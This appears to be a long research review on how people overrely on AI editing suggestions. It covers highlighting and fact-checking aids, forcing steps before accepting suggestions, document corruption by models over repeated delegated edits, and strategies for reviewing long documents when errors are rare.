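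Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the comparison between the groups suggests that the highlights did help with the planted errors. Editors may therefore be as bad at judging a checking aid as they are at judging their own checking, and a company that chooses an aid by asking its users could easily pick the wrong one.

### Explanations and uncertainty marks

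A reading experiment found a similar mismatch. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions about a fictional company's documents. Participants could open the documents and were given a model's answers, which sometimes contained false or unsupported sentences. They got 78.1% of the questions right without highlights, 84.4% when suspicious sentences were highlighted in one colour, and 87.5% when one colour marked claims that contradicted the documents and another marked claims that the documents didn't support.

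Adding a short explanation of each highlight gave 86.9%, which was no measurable improvement, although participants tended to rank this version as the most useful. They also opened the original documents less often with it (9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12), but the evidence for this difference was weak. Some wrote that the explanations let them answer immediately, so an explanation can apparently replace a check that the reader would otherwise have made.

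The highlights in this experiment, which came from GPT-5, were unusually accurate. GPT-5 flagged all 104 false or unsupported sentences and only 19 of the 501 correct ones. In a final round, Kamei and colleagues deliberately gave half of the answers wrong highlights. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right on those answers and 90.0% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so this is only a first indication of the harm wrong highlights do.

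Software often can't compare a claim with a trusted document, and may use the model's uncertainty instead. One common method has the model answer several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for marking uncertain passages, points out that this fails when the model repeats the same false claim every time. The closed zoo could well be such a case if most of the pages the model learned from date from when it was open. The paper also warns that users may assume unmarked passages have been checked.

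*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty in a large experiment on decisions made with a model's help. Marking individual words or parts of words made people agree with the model more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. A warning in an editor is instead meant to help people catch errors and prompt them to check claims.

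### Fact-checking software and source links

Software can also do the search itself. Laban and colleagues suggested this for future versions of InkSync, but considered it difficult with the models of 2023. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes a tool that splits a text into individual claims, retrieves evidence for each from several sources, and judges whether the evidence supports it. The user can see the evidence behind each judgement, and the tool also gives the whole text a credibility score. For an editor, the judgements on single claims are more useful than the score, because a text with 19 true claims and one false claim might still score well.

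Such help can improve people's accuracy substantially. *CANDY* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people in China, from elementary school pupils to master's students, judged whether claims were true. On claims from before 2023, they were right 58% to 73% of the time alone, depending on their level of education. This rose to 79% to 85% with a language model's help, and to 81% to 88% with web search as well. The model alone scored 78%, so the youngest group did barely better with its help than the model did alone, while the master's students with the model clearly outperformed both the model alone and themselves alone. On later claims, the model alone scored only 71%, and web search added up to six points. The participants' only task was to judge claims, whereas an editor has to want to check a claim before this help is of any use.

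*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows how many of a text's claims have been verified. Among 81 participants, those who saw an idealized version rated true texts far above fabricated ones, while those who saw no signal couldn't tell them apart. This result shows what readers could do with a reliable checker, but a real checker would make mistakes, and readers who relied on it would tend to repeat them.

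Few researchers have put such a checker into an editor and counted the errors people still miss. In *TranslationCorrect*, for example, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) built automatic error prediction into a translation editor, but their user study measured how demanding people found the work.

Source links are a simpler aid and are now common in chatbots. They help only if people open them, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people rarely did. It also cites evidence that the links can be wrong or fail to support the statement they follow. Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing the relevant passage from the source next to the answer, so they wouldn't have to search a long page for one sentence.

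*PaperTrail* (2026) is the closest test of this idea in an editor. Its software broke a model's answers about research papers into claims and matched each one with evidence from the papers. Twenty-six researchers edited model-written text with this tool and with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less when they could see the matched evidence, but edited the text in much the same way. They valued checking individual claims in principle, but time pressure, slow software and a complicated interface made it difficult.

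Even people whose work depends on accurate sources skip easy checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined scholarly papers for references to works that don't exist, an error that a single search would often reveal. These references were still increasing when the data ended in late 2025, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers who cited them already had search engines, and most probably knew that models can invent references.

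## Making editors think before they accept

Software can also require a step before people can accept a suggestion, to make them think about it first. Such a step is called a *cognitive forcing function*. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may have to go through a checklist, pause for a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In medicine, these steps seem to work better than teaching doctors about their biases beforehand. The evidence on AI suggestions is more mixed, and almost none of it concerns factual errors in edited text.

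### Forcing steps in a meal-planning task

The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace a quarter of the time.

In two versions of the task, people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Three other versions each had a forcing step, in which people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. In a sixth version, people had no AI.

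| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who went through them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, they did no better than people who used the AI without the steps. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, because they didn't take some of its good advice. The averages suggest they scored about 67% on those questions, compared with 72% without the steps.

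Buçinca and colleagues also report, on limited evidence, a trade-off in which the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly from each other in overreliance or ratings. People found them more complex than plain explanations, but didn't trust or like them significantly less. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system tended to do worse, which could happen with any design because people who trust an AI follow it more.

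Still, people may well dislike being made to think. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps in this experiment helped people find the right ingredient by nearly the same amount whether or not they enjoyed thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. People who enjoyed thinking found it 29% of the time with a forcing step and 8% without, and the others found it 26% and 9% of the time. The groups differed more on the complete answer, which included choosing the best replacement. The experiment's well-known finding that forcing steps mostly help people who enjoy thinking therefore depends on which of these results is counted.

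### Questions about assumptions and about what could go wrong

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to editing, in which 214 people reviewed a model's work on five writing tasks. In each task, participants first saw a plan listing the steps the model proposed to take, then a draft based on it. GPT-4o had written both in advance, so everyone reviewed the same texts. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing step, rated it again and wrote feedback. Good feedback could earn them a bonus.

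The first task was a short warm-up about a library notice, and the third was a persuasive essay. Neither contained a seeded error. The other three did:

- In a report on user reviews of an app, the plan said to emphasize the positives, although many of the reviews were complaints.
- In a summary of a city council meeting, the plan left out the follow-up actions that the task had asked for.
- In a news summary, the plan included irrelevant steps.

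One group answered questions about assumptions: they picked at least one step of the plan and either chose the assumptions behind it from two options or wrote their own. A second group answered what-if questions, picking the most critical step and describing in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". None of the questions had right or wrong answers.

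Some of the options gave strong hints, though. For the faulty step in the app report, one option was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence "and that is most important", and the other was that a balanced view is more persuasive. These options nearly gave away the error to anyone who opened the question. The what-if questions followed one template across all tasks and had no such hints, so a difference between the two groups may partly reflect the hints rather than the kind of thinking. For the council summary, no question could point to the missing step, because participants could only select steps that were there.

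None of the seeded errors was a false statement about the world, and participants didn't edit the drafts. The council summary does contain two factual claims that its source doesn't support, apparently by accident. It says that Councilmember Richardson introduced the motion and that it passed unanimously. The transcript mentions Richardson only during the vote and records only that the motion carried. Ghosh and colleagues scored the feedback against the seeded errors, so a participant who caught either unsupported claim but not the missing follow-up actions would presumably have been scored as missing the seeded error.

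### Two analyses with opposite results

According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively. On the three tasks with seeded errors, the assumptions group accepted the faulty work least often and the what-if group most often (p = 0.008). The effect size (Cramér's V) was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for groups of this size means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points.

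But neither group differed significantly from the control group, which had no forcing step. The main results therefore favour one kind of question over the other without showing that either is better than a "Proceed" button. The test also treated every response as independent, although each person gave three.

The assumptions group also changed their readiness ratings more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between participants. How often people change their ratings is also a poor measure of success, because they can change them in the wrong direction.

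In an adjusted analysis in the appendix, the four groups come out in exactly the reverse of their order in the main results. The analysis measures how often people's feedback was accurate, meaning that they correctly recognized whether the work contained an error. The assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, with an odds ratio of 0.45 (p = 0.002), where 1 would mean no difference.

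| Group | Rank in the main results | Accuracy in the adjusted analysis | Accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 (most accurate) | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

Adjustment alone is very unlikely to do this, because participants were assigned to the groups in rotation and the groups didn't differ significantly in the traits the researchers tested. The differences between tasks also reversed, even though everyone did all five tasks. In the main results, feedback was less accurate on the tasks with seeded errors, but in the adjusted analysis it was more accurate.

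The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. Some of the paper's wording suggests this, such as the statement that the assumptions questions made people less likely to be "incorrectly detecting" errors or their absence, which fits only if the percentages are error rates. A swap would also explain the strange finding that more open-minded people gave less accurate feedback.

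If there was a swap, the assumptions questions worked better than the control condition, and the evidence for them is stronger than the study's main results suggest. If the appendix is correct as printed, the questions made people worse at judging the work. It isn't clear from the paper which is true, and at least one of its numbers looks wrong either way. For the same comparison between the assumptions and control groups, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.33 after correction for multiple comparisons, but an odds ratio of 0.45 with the reported uncertainty should give about 0.01.

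Someone choosing an interface shouldn't rely on this study until the researchers have clarified the coding. At most, it's a reason to test questions about assumptions before what-if questions.

### The questions people found helpful

Participants rated the combination of assumptions and what-if questions as significantly more helpful than either kind alone, and their ratings for the two kinds didn't differ significantly. These results don't support the abstract's claim that people also found the what-if questions more helpful, which would mean that they preferred the less effective kind.

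In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues had 12 people try both kinds of question and the control condition. Six preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions and one preferred no questions. When asked which they would want in everyday tools, five chose assumptions and three chose what-if. If anything, the interviews favor the assumptions questions, while the abstract favors the what-if questions.

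People found the combination the most helpful, yet it didn't significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other condition. They also found it more mentally demanding than the assumptions questions alone. Answering more questions may make people feel they have reviewed more thoroughly when they haven't.

The interviews do suggest that the questions could help, because people often went back to the source material while answering them, including some who had barely looked at it before. One participant realized that a step in the plan seemed to assume information missing from the source. An editor checking a shortened sentence against the original draft could benefit in the same way. But one participant said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process", and an editor with five minutes for an email might well feel the same.

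### Accepting less text is not the same as catching errors

Two other studies from 2026 tried gentler ways to make writers think about the model's influence. Both measured how much of the model's text or wording people used, but not how many errors they caught.

Welzel and Vincent built a reflective writing interface, an editor with a side panel of bars. Writers paste in a model's output, and the bars show how similar their own text is to it as they type. Four students tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the bars that they could rely on the model more.

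These reactions suggest that people notice the bars and respond to them, but four people can't show much more than that. The bars don't help with factual errors because they measure similarity, and rewording a false claim lowers any similarity score even though the claim is still false.

Another approach may be to change the form of the suggestion. In Welzel and Vincent's main experiment, participants who saw a complete answer wrote texts that shared more words with it than the texts of people who hadn't seen it (0.128 compared with 0.104 on their measure of overlap). When participants saw only an outline, the difference was tiny (0.087 compared with 0.082). The two formats came with different tasks, which may explain some of this. Still, an outline point such as "suggest an attraction for the children" contains no claim about a particular zoo, so the writer has to find one.

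In the second study, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Three of the four groups first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers had made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey.

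According to the abstract, the chart reduced reliance by 20% on average, but only one of the three groups with a chart differed significantly from the group without one. In that group, 24% of the finished text came from the model, compared with 36% in the group without a chart. The share of suggestions that people accepted was not significantly lower (7.7% compared with 8.7%).

Even the significant result may not be due entirely to the chart. The group without a chart answered the 15 survey questions before writing, while the group with the significant result answered them afterwards. Answering them first could have tired people or changed how they approached the writing. The test also treated two texts by the same person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

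Participants wrote about things like their favourite food or asked a boss for two weeks' leave, so they had little to fact-check. Someone who uses less of a model's text will usually let in fewer false claims, but only because they let in fewer claims overall. Gao and colleagues reasonably point out that writers may ignore or feel overwhelmed by an intervention on every suggestion. A single message before the work starts avoids this, but it can't direct an editor to a particular sentence, such as the one about the zoo.

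### When a prompt is worth the time

Thinking harder helps most when the person already has the information they need. The meal photos showed the ingredients, and the reviewers of the app report had the reviews. But an editor who doesn't know that a zoo has closed won't find out by thinking longer. A forcing step for a factual claim should therefore send the editor to a source.

Suppose the model suggests "The children will love the city zoo." When the editor clicks Accept, the software could show this prompt:

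> This is only good advice if the zoo is open on the customer's travel dates. Where did you check that?

The editor could then paste in a link, leave the sentence out or keep it marked as unchecked. The third option is needed because people who must provide a link to continue may paste in the first one they find. With a marked sentence, a later reviewer can at least see where to look. Naming the assumption helps the editor see what to search for, and the model can point out that it matters whether the zoo is open even without having that information. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues tested a prompt like this, so how well it would work is a guess.

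Whether it's worth using depends on what it costs and what it prevents. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes forcing steps in these terms, as a way of changing the cost of thinking. For an editing process, a rough calculation is:

time per extra error stopped = time per prompt ÷ (share of prompted suggestions that are false × increase in the prevented share)

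Suppose answering the prompt takes 45 seconds, about as long as a check in InkSync, and raises the prevented share of errors by 40 percentage points. If half of the suggestions are false, as in the second InkSync study, editors spend just under four minutes for each extra error stopped. If one in 20 is false, they spend more than 37 minutes, which few people would do for a travel email.

Showing the prompt less often can reduce the time spent per error. Imagine 100 suggestions, five of them false, and a prompt that appears only on the 20 that mention opening times, prices, dates or safety. If four of the five false suggestions are among those 20, the time drops to about nine minutes per error. The fifth gets no prompt, which may be acceptable if it only slightly overstates how nice a beach is. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases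 where they are likely to improve the decision. They would take the AI's uncertainty into account, but a model can assign high confidence to a false claim, so it is probably safer to choose cases by the kind of claim and the harm it could do.

If checking takes too long, making it easier may be better than making it compulsory. A 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers lists several emerging remedies for overreliance, including forcing functions, explanations designed to help people verify an answer, and critiques that the AI writes of its own output.

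The calculation leaves out good suggestions that people reject because a prompt made them suspicious. In the meal experiment, the forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about five points when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Whether the steps are worth using depends on how much harm a missed error does.

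People may also start clicking through the prompts, just as they may stop noticing warnings, and neither experiment lasted longer than about an hour. A company that introduces such a prompt can watch for this by logging how long people take to answer it, since an editor who answers each one in two seconds isn't checking the suggestions.

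## Reviewing long documents when errors are rare

A prompt that appears when an editor clicks Accept doesn't help in delegated editing, because nobody clicks Accept. For example, a person might ask a model to reorganize, shorten and update a 30-page report. The report comes back with hundreds of changes, and the person has made no decision about any of them.

An error made early in a series of edits may spread to later ones. Suppose the model changes a project's start date from 12 May to 21 May in step 3, then builds a timetable from the text in step 7. The timetable will contain several wrong dates, all consistent with the date in the text. Someone who compares the versions from before and after step 7 will find nothing wrong, and would have to go back to the original to see the error.

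### How much damage models do over 20 edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how intact documents remain when people delegate work on them to language models. It tests 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Writing out the correct result of every edit would have taken experts a lot of work, so the researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. For example, they might ask the model to split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files back into one ledger. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the document it started with. Software compares the original and final ledgers entry by entry and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the content survived.

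Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and each edit started from the previous edit's output. Most documents were 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model also received some irrelevant files, as it might when used at work.

No person reviewed the documents, so the results show how much there is to catch, but not how much a reviewer would catch. A missing ledger entry lowers the score just as a wrong amount does, so the score isn't a count of false statements. A model could also split the ledger badly and still score well if it managed to put it back together.

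The three frontier models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits. GPT-5.4's score was 94.3 after two edits, 79.4 after ten and 71.5 after 20. Individual documents rarely declined as steadily as these averages. They often came back from a round trip almost intact, then lost ten points or more in a single round trip. These large drops, which the researchers call critical failures, account for 81% to 86% of what the three models lost.

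| Model | Documents with a critical failure after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

Judging by the researchers' averages, a document with at least one critical failure lost about 50 points to such failures. Smaller losses totaled only 3 to 6 points per document for the three frontier models. Someone reviewing delegated work therefore has to find both the documents in which a step went badly wrong and the few small errors in documents that are otherwise fine.

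Better models also do damage that is harder to see. In 38 of the domains, the researchers counted items such as ingredients in a recipe before and after each round trip. If 20 ingredients go in and 18 come out, 10 points of the loss count as deletion, and any further loss counts as corruption (content that is present but wrong). Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer may notice that a recipe is shorter, but has to read it line by line to find a changed amount.

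In a test on five documents that the researchers cut to different lengths, GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits fell from 91.4 at about 1,000 tokens to 59.9 at about 10,000. It scored 87 when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, but 67 when the edits varied. Leaving out the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Someone who delegates a long job can apply these results by handing over one section at a time, with only the files that section needs.

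Microsoft Research's follow-up post from May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps and notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work. In the study, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse (68.3) when it could use tools to run code and edit files, but the researchers caution that their tool setup was simpler than those in commercial products. The damage also depended heavily on the type of document. The strong models lost less than 1% on average when they edited Python code, and damage was generally worse in ordinary prose than in structured documents.

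No results for later models seem to have appeared. Those models probably do better, since GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, in a version 16 months newer, scored 71.5. But a reviewer can't assume the problem has gone away.

### How often newer models get facts wrong

Error rates for chatbot answers give a rough idea of how many false claims a model might add to a document. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5 Thinking, a model from August 2025, were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. AIgazine, citing a later OpenAI document, reports a rate of 0.8% for its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The rates in that document aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because it gives 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

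In a document with 200 new claims, an error rate of 0.8% would mean one or two false claims, and a rate of 4.5% would mean nine. An answer that makes several claims is also more likely to contain an error than any single claim is. In the same test of GPT-5.2 Thinking, 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error.

The rates have probably fallen further since. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. OpenAI chose the questions, and the figure only compares two models, so an editor can't tell from it how many false claims to expect.

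Models that recall more facts don't always make fewer false claims, because they may also guess more often. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports that Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on avoiding wrong answers when it couldn't recall the right one. Anthropic, which makes both models, found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. It also found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Editors therefore can't rely on hesitant wording to find the few false claims.

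### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in 100 did. People also lose vigilance over time, so in a long review an editor may be less alert at suggestion 180 than at suggestion 10, however many errors there are.

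Editors can miss rare errors without being careless. Signal detection theory predicts that even an editor who makes as few wrong decisions as possible will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. An editor with a d′ of 2, for example, is fairly good at telling false suggestions from true ones. If half of the suggestions are false, this editor does best by rejecting any that seem more likely false than true, which catches 84% of the false ones. If 2% are false, most suggestions that look slightly wrong are true, so the editor should reject only those that look very wrong, which catches 17% of the false ones.

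This calculation assumes the editor considers accepting a false claim no worse than rejecting a true one. If accepting a false claim does 49 times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the best strategy again catches 84% of errors but also rejects 16% of true suggestions. Looking claims up avoids this trade-off, because a search can show that a claim is false even when nothing about it seemed wrong.

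There is little direct evidence on factual errors in edited text. The dictated medical notes described earlier fit the pattern, but the transcriptionists and physicians had such different jobs that comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of errors being rare.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether people rely more on an AI tool after seeing it make fewer errors. Each of the 577 US adults in the experiment saw ten attempts by a tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid money from their own allowance for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success, so a higher bid was a sign of greater reliance.

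The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams led to slightly lower bids than failures on complex ones (23 cents compared with 25), but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers had expected failures on easy things to put people off more. In a later subgroup analysis, they found this effect only among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, and only after five failures.

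The experiment supports one part of the argument about rare errors, that people rely more on a tool when they see it fail less often. It doesn't show that they miss more errors as a result, because Anthis and colleagues showed participants every failure and never asked them to find any. Editors see only the errors they catch, so an editor who misses most errors is in much the same position as the one-failure group.

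The bids also changed less than the failure rate did. If the tool had kept failing at the same rate, a chance at the 50 cents would have been worth 45 cents to someone who had seen one failure and 25 cents to someone who had seen five. The bids differed by only six cents, not 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may have made them doubt their chances even when the tool had done well. Still, the small difference is a reason not to assume that editors will start checking less carefully as quickly as models improve.

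### Four false suggestions among 200

Suppose a model suggests 200 edits to a long travel guide, and four of them are false. Editors in the second InkSync study kept out 23% of false suggestions without checking aids and 44% with them. At those rates, about three of the four would end up in the guide without the aids and about two with them.

The improvement takes time. In that study, editors checked about a third of the suggestions, at 44 seconds per check. For 200 suggestions, that would be about 68 checks, which would take 50 minutes and stop less than one extra error. Checking all 200 would take about 2 hours 27 minutes, or 37 minutes for each false suggestion. Editors may catch fewer errors than both estimates assume when errors are rare, because half of the suggestions in the study were false.

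An editor can save time by checking only edits that change or add a name, number or date, or that make a new claim. For example, these might make up 60 of the 200 edits and include three of the four false ones.

| What the editor checks | Time for checks | False statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | About 3 |
| A third of the edits, as in InkSync | 50 minutes | About 2 |
| The 60 edits with names, numbers, dates or new claims | 44 minutes | 1 |
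| All 200 edits | 2 hours 27 minutes | 0 |

The last two rows assume that every check gives the right answer, which is optimistic. If so, the selective check takes an hour and 43 minutes less than checking everything and misses one error. That error might be a dropped condition. If the guide said "you can swim here when a lifeguard is on duty" and the model shortened it to "you can swim here", the edit would contain no name, number, date or new claim, but it could be the most dangerous of the four errors.

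The saving depends on how many of the errors are among the edits the filter selects. If the 60 edits contained only one of the four false suggestions, checking them would work no better than checking 60 edits at random. Nobody seems to have measured how many of a model's false edits a filter like this would select, so a company should first check all the edits in a few documents and see which errors the filter would have missed.

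### An order for reviewing a long document

It makes sense to start with quick checks that cover the whole document, then spend the remaining time on individual claims. Some of these steps have better evidence than others, and no experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Support from experiments with people |
|---|---|
| Compare the final version with the original | Weak. Professional translators had the original beside them and still missed 56% of planted errors without highlights |
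| Look for deletions | None |
| Check new claims against sources | The best supported, by the gain in the second InkSync study |
| Have a second person sample the rest | Partial. Auditors in the InkSync study marked about half of the false statements, but they reviewed whole emails rather than samples |

Reviewers should compare the latest version with the original document, because comparing each version only with the one before can miss errors that the model has since built on. Saved copies of the versions in between help reviewers find which step introduced an error. If the model has moved whole sections, ordinary comparison software may mark nearly everything as changed, so it helps to extract the names, numbers and dates from both versions and compare the lists.

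Asking another model to compare the versions is not reliable enough to replace this step. Laban, Schnabel and Neville had GPT-5.4 rate how well pairs of documents matched and compared its ratings with their own software's scores. The correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 for pairs of similar length, where missing text didn't reveal the problem. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents highly because these looked so much like the originals.

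The reviewer can look for deletions by first counting sections, table rows and list items in both versions, which should expose the larger losses within minutes. Small deletions take longer because the reviewer has to read each one and decide whether the sentence still means the same without the deleted words. Words such as "only", "unless" and "as needed" deserve particular attention.

A reviewer checking new claims against sources should start with those that other parts of the document depend on, such as a date that determines a timetable, and those that could do the most harm if wrong.

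In the travel guide, this leaves 140 edits for the second person, one of them false. Checking a random 30 at 44 seconds each takes 22 minutes and has only a 21% chance of catching the false edit in the sample. A sample is better for roughly estimating how many errors remain. If all 30 edits are correct, as many as 11 of the 140 could still be false without making that result very surprising. If the sample does contain an error, the safest response is to check the other 110 edits, which would take about 80 more minutes.
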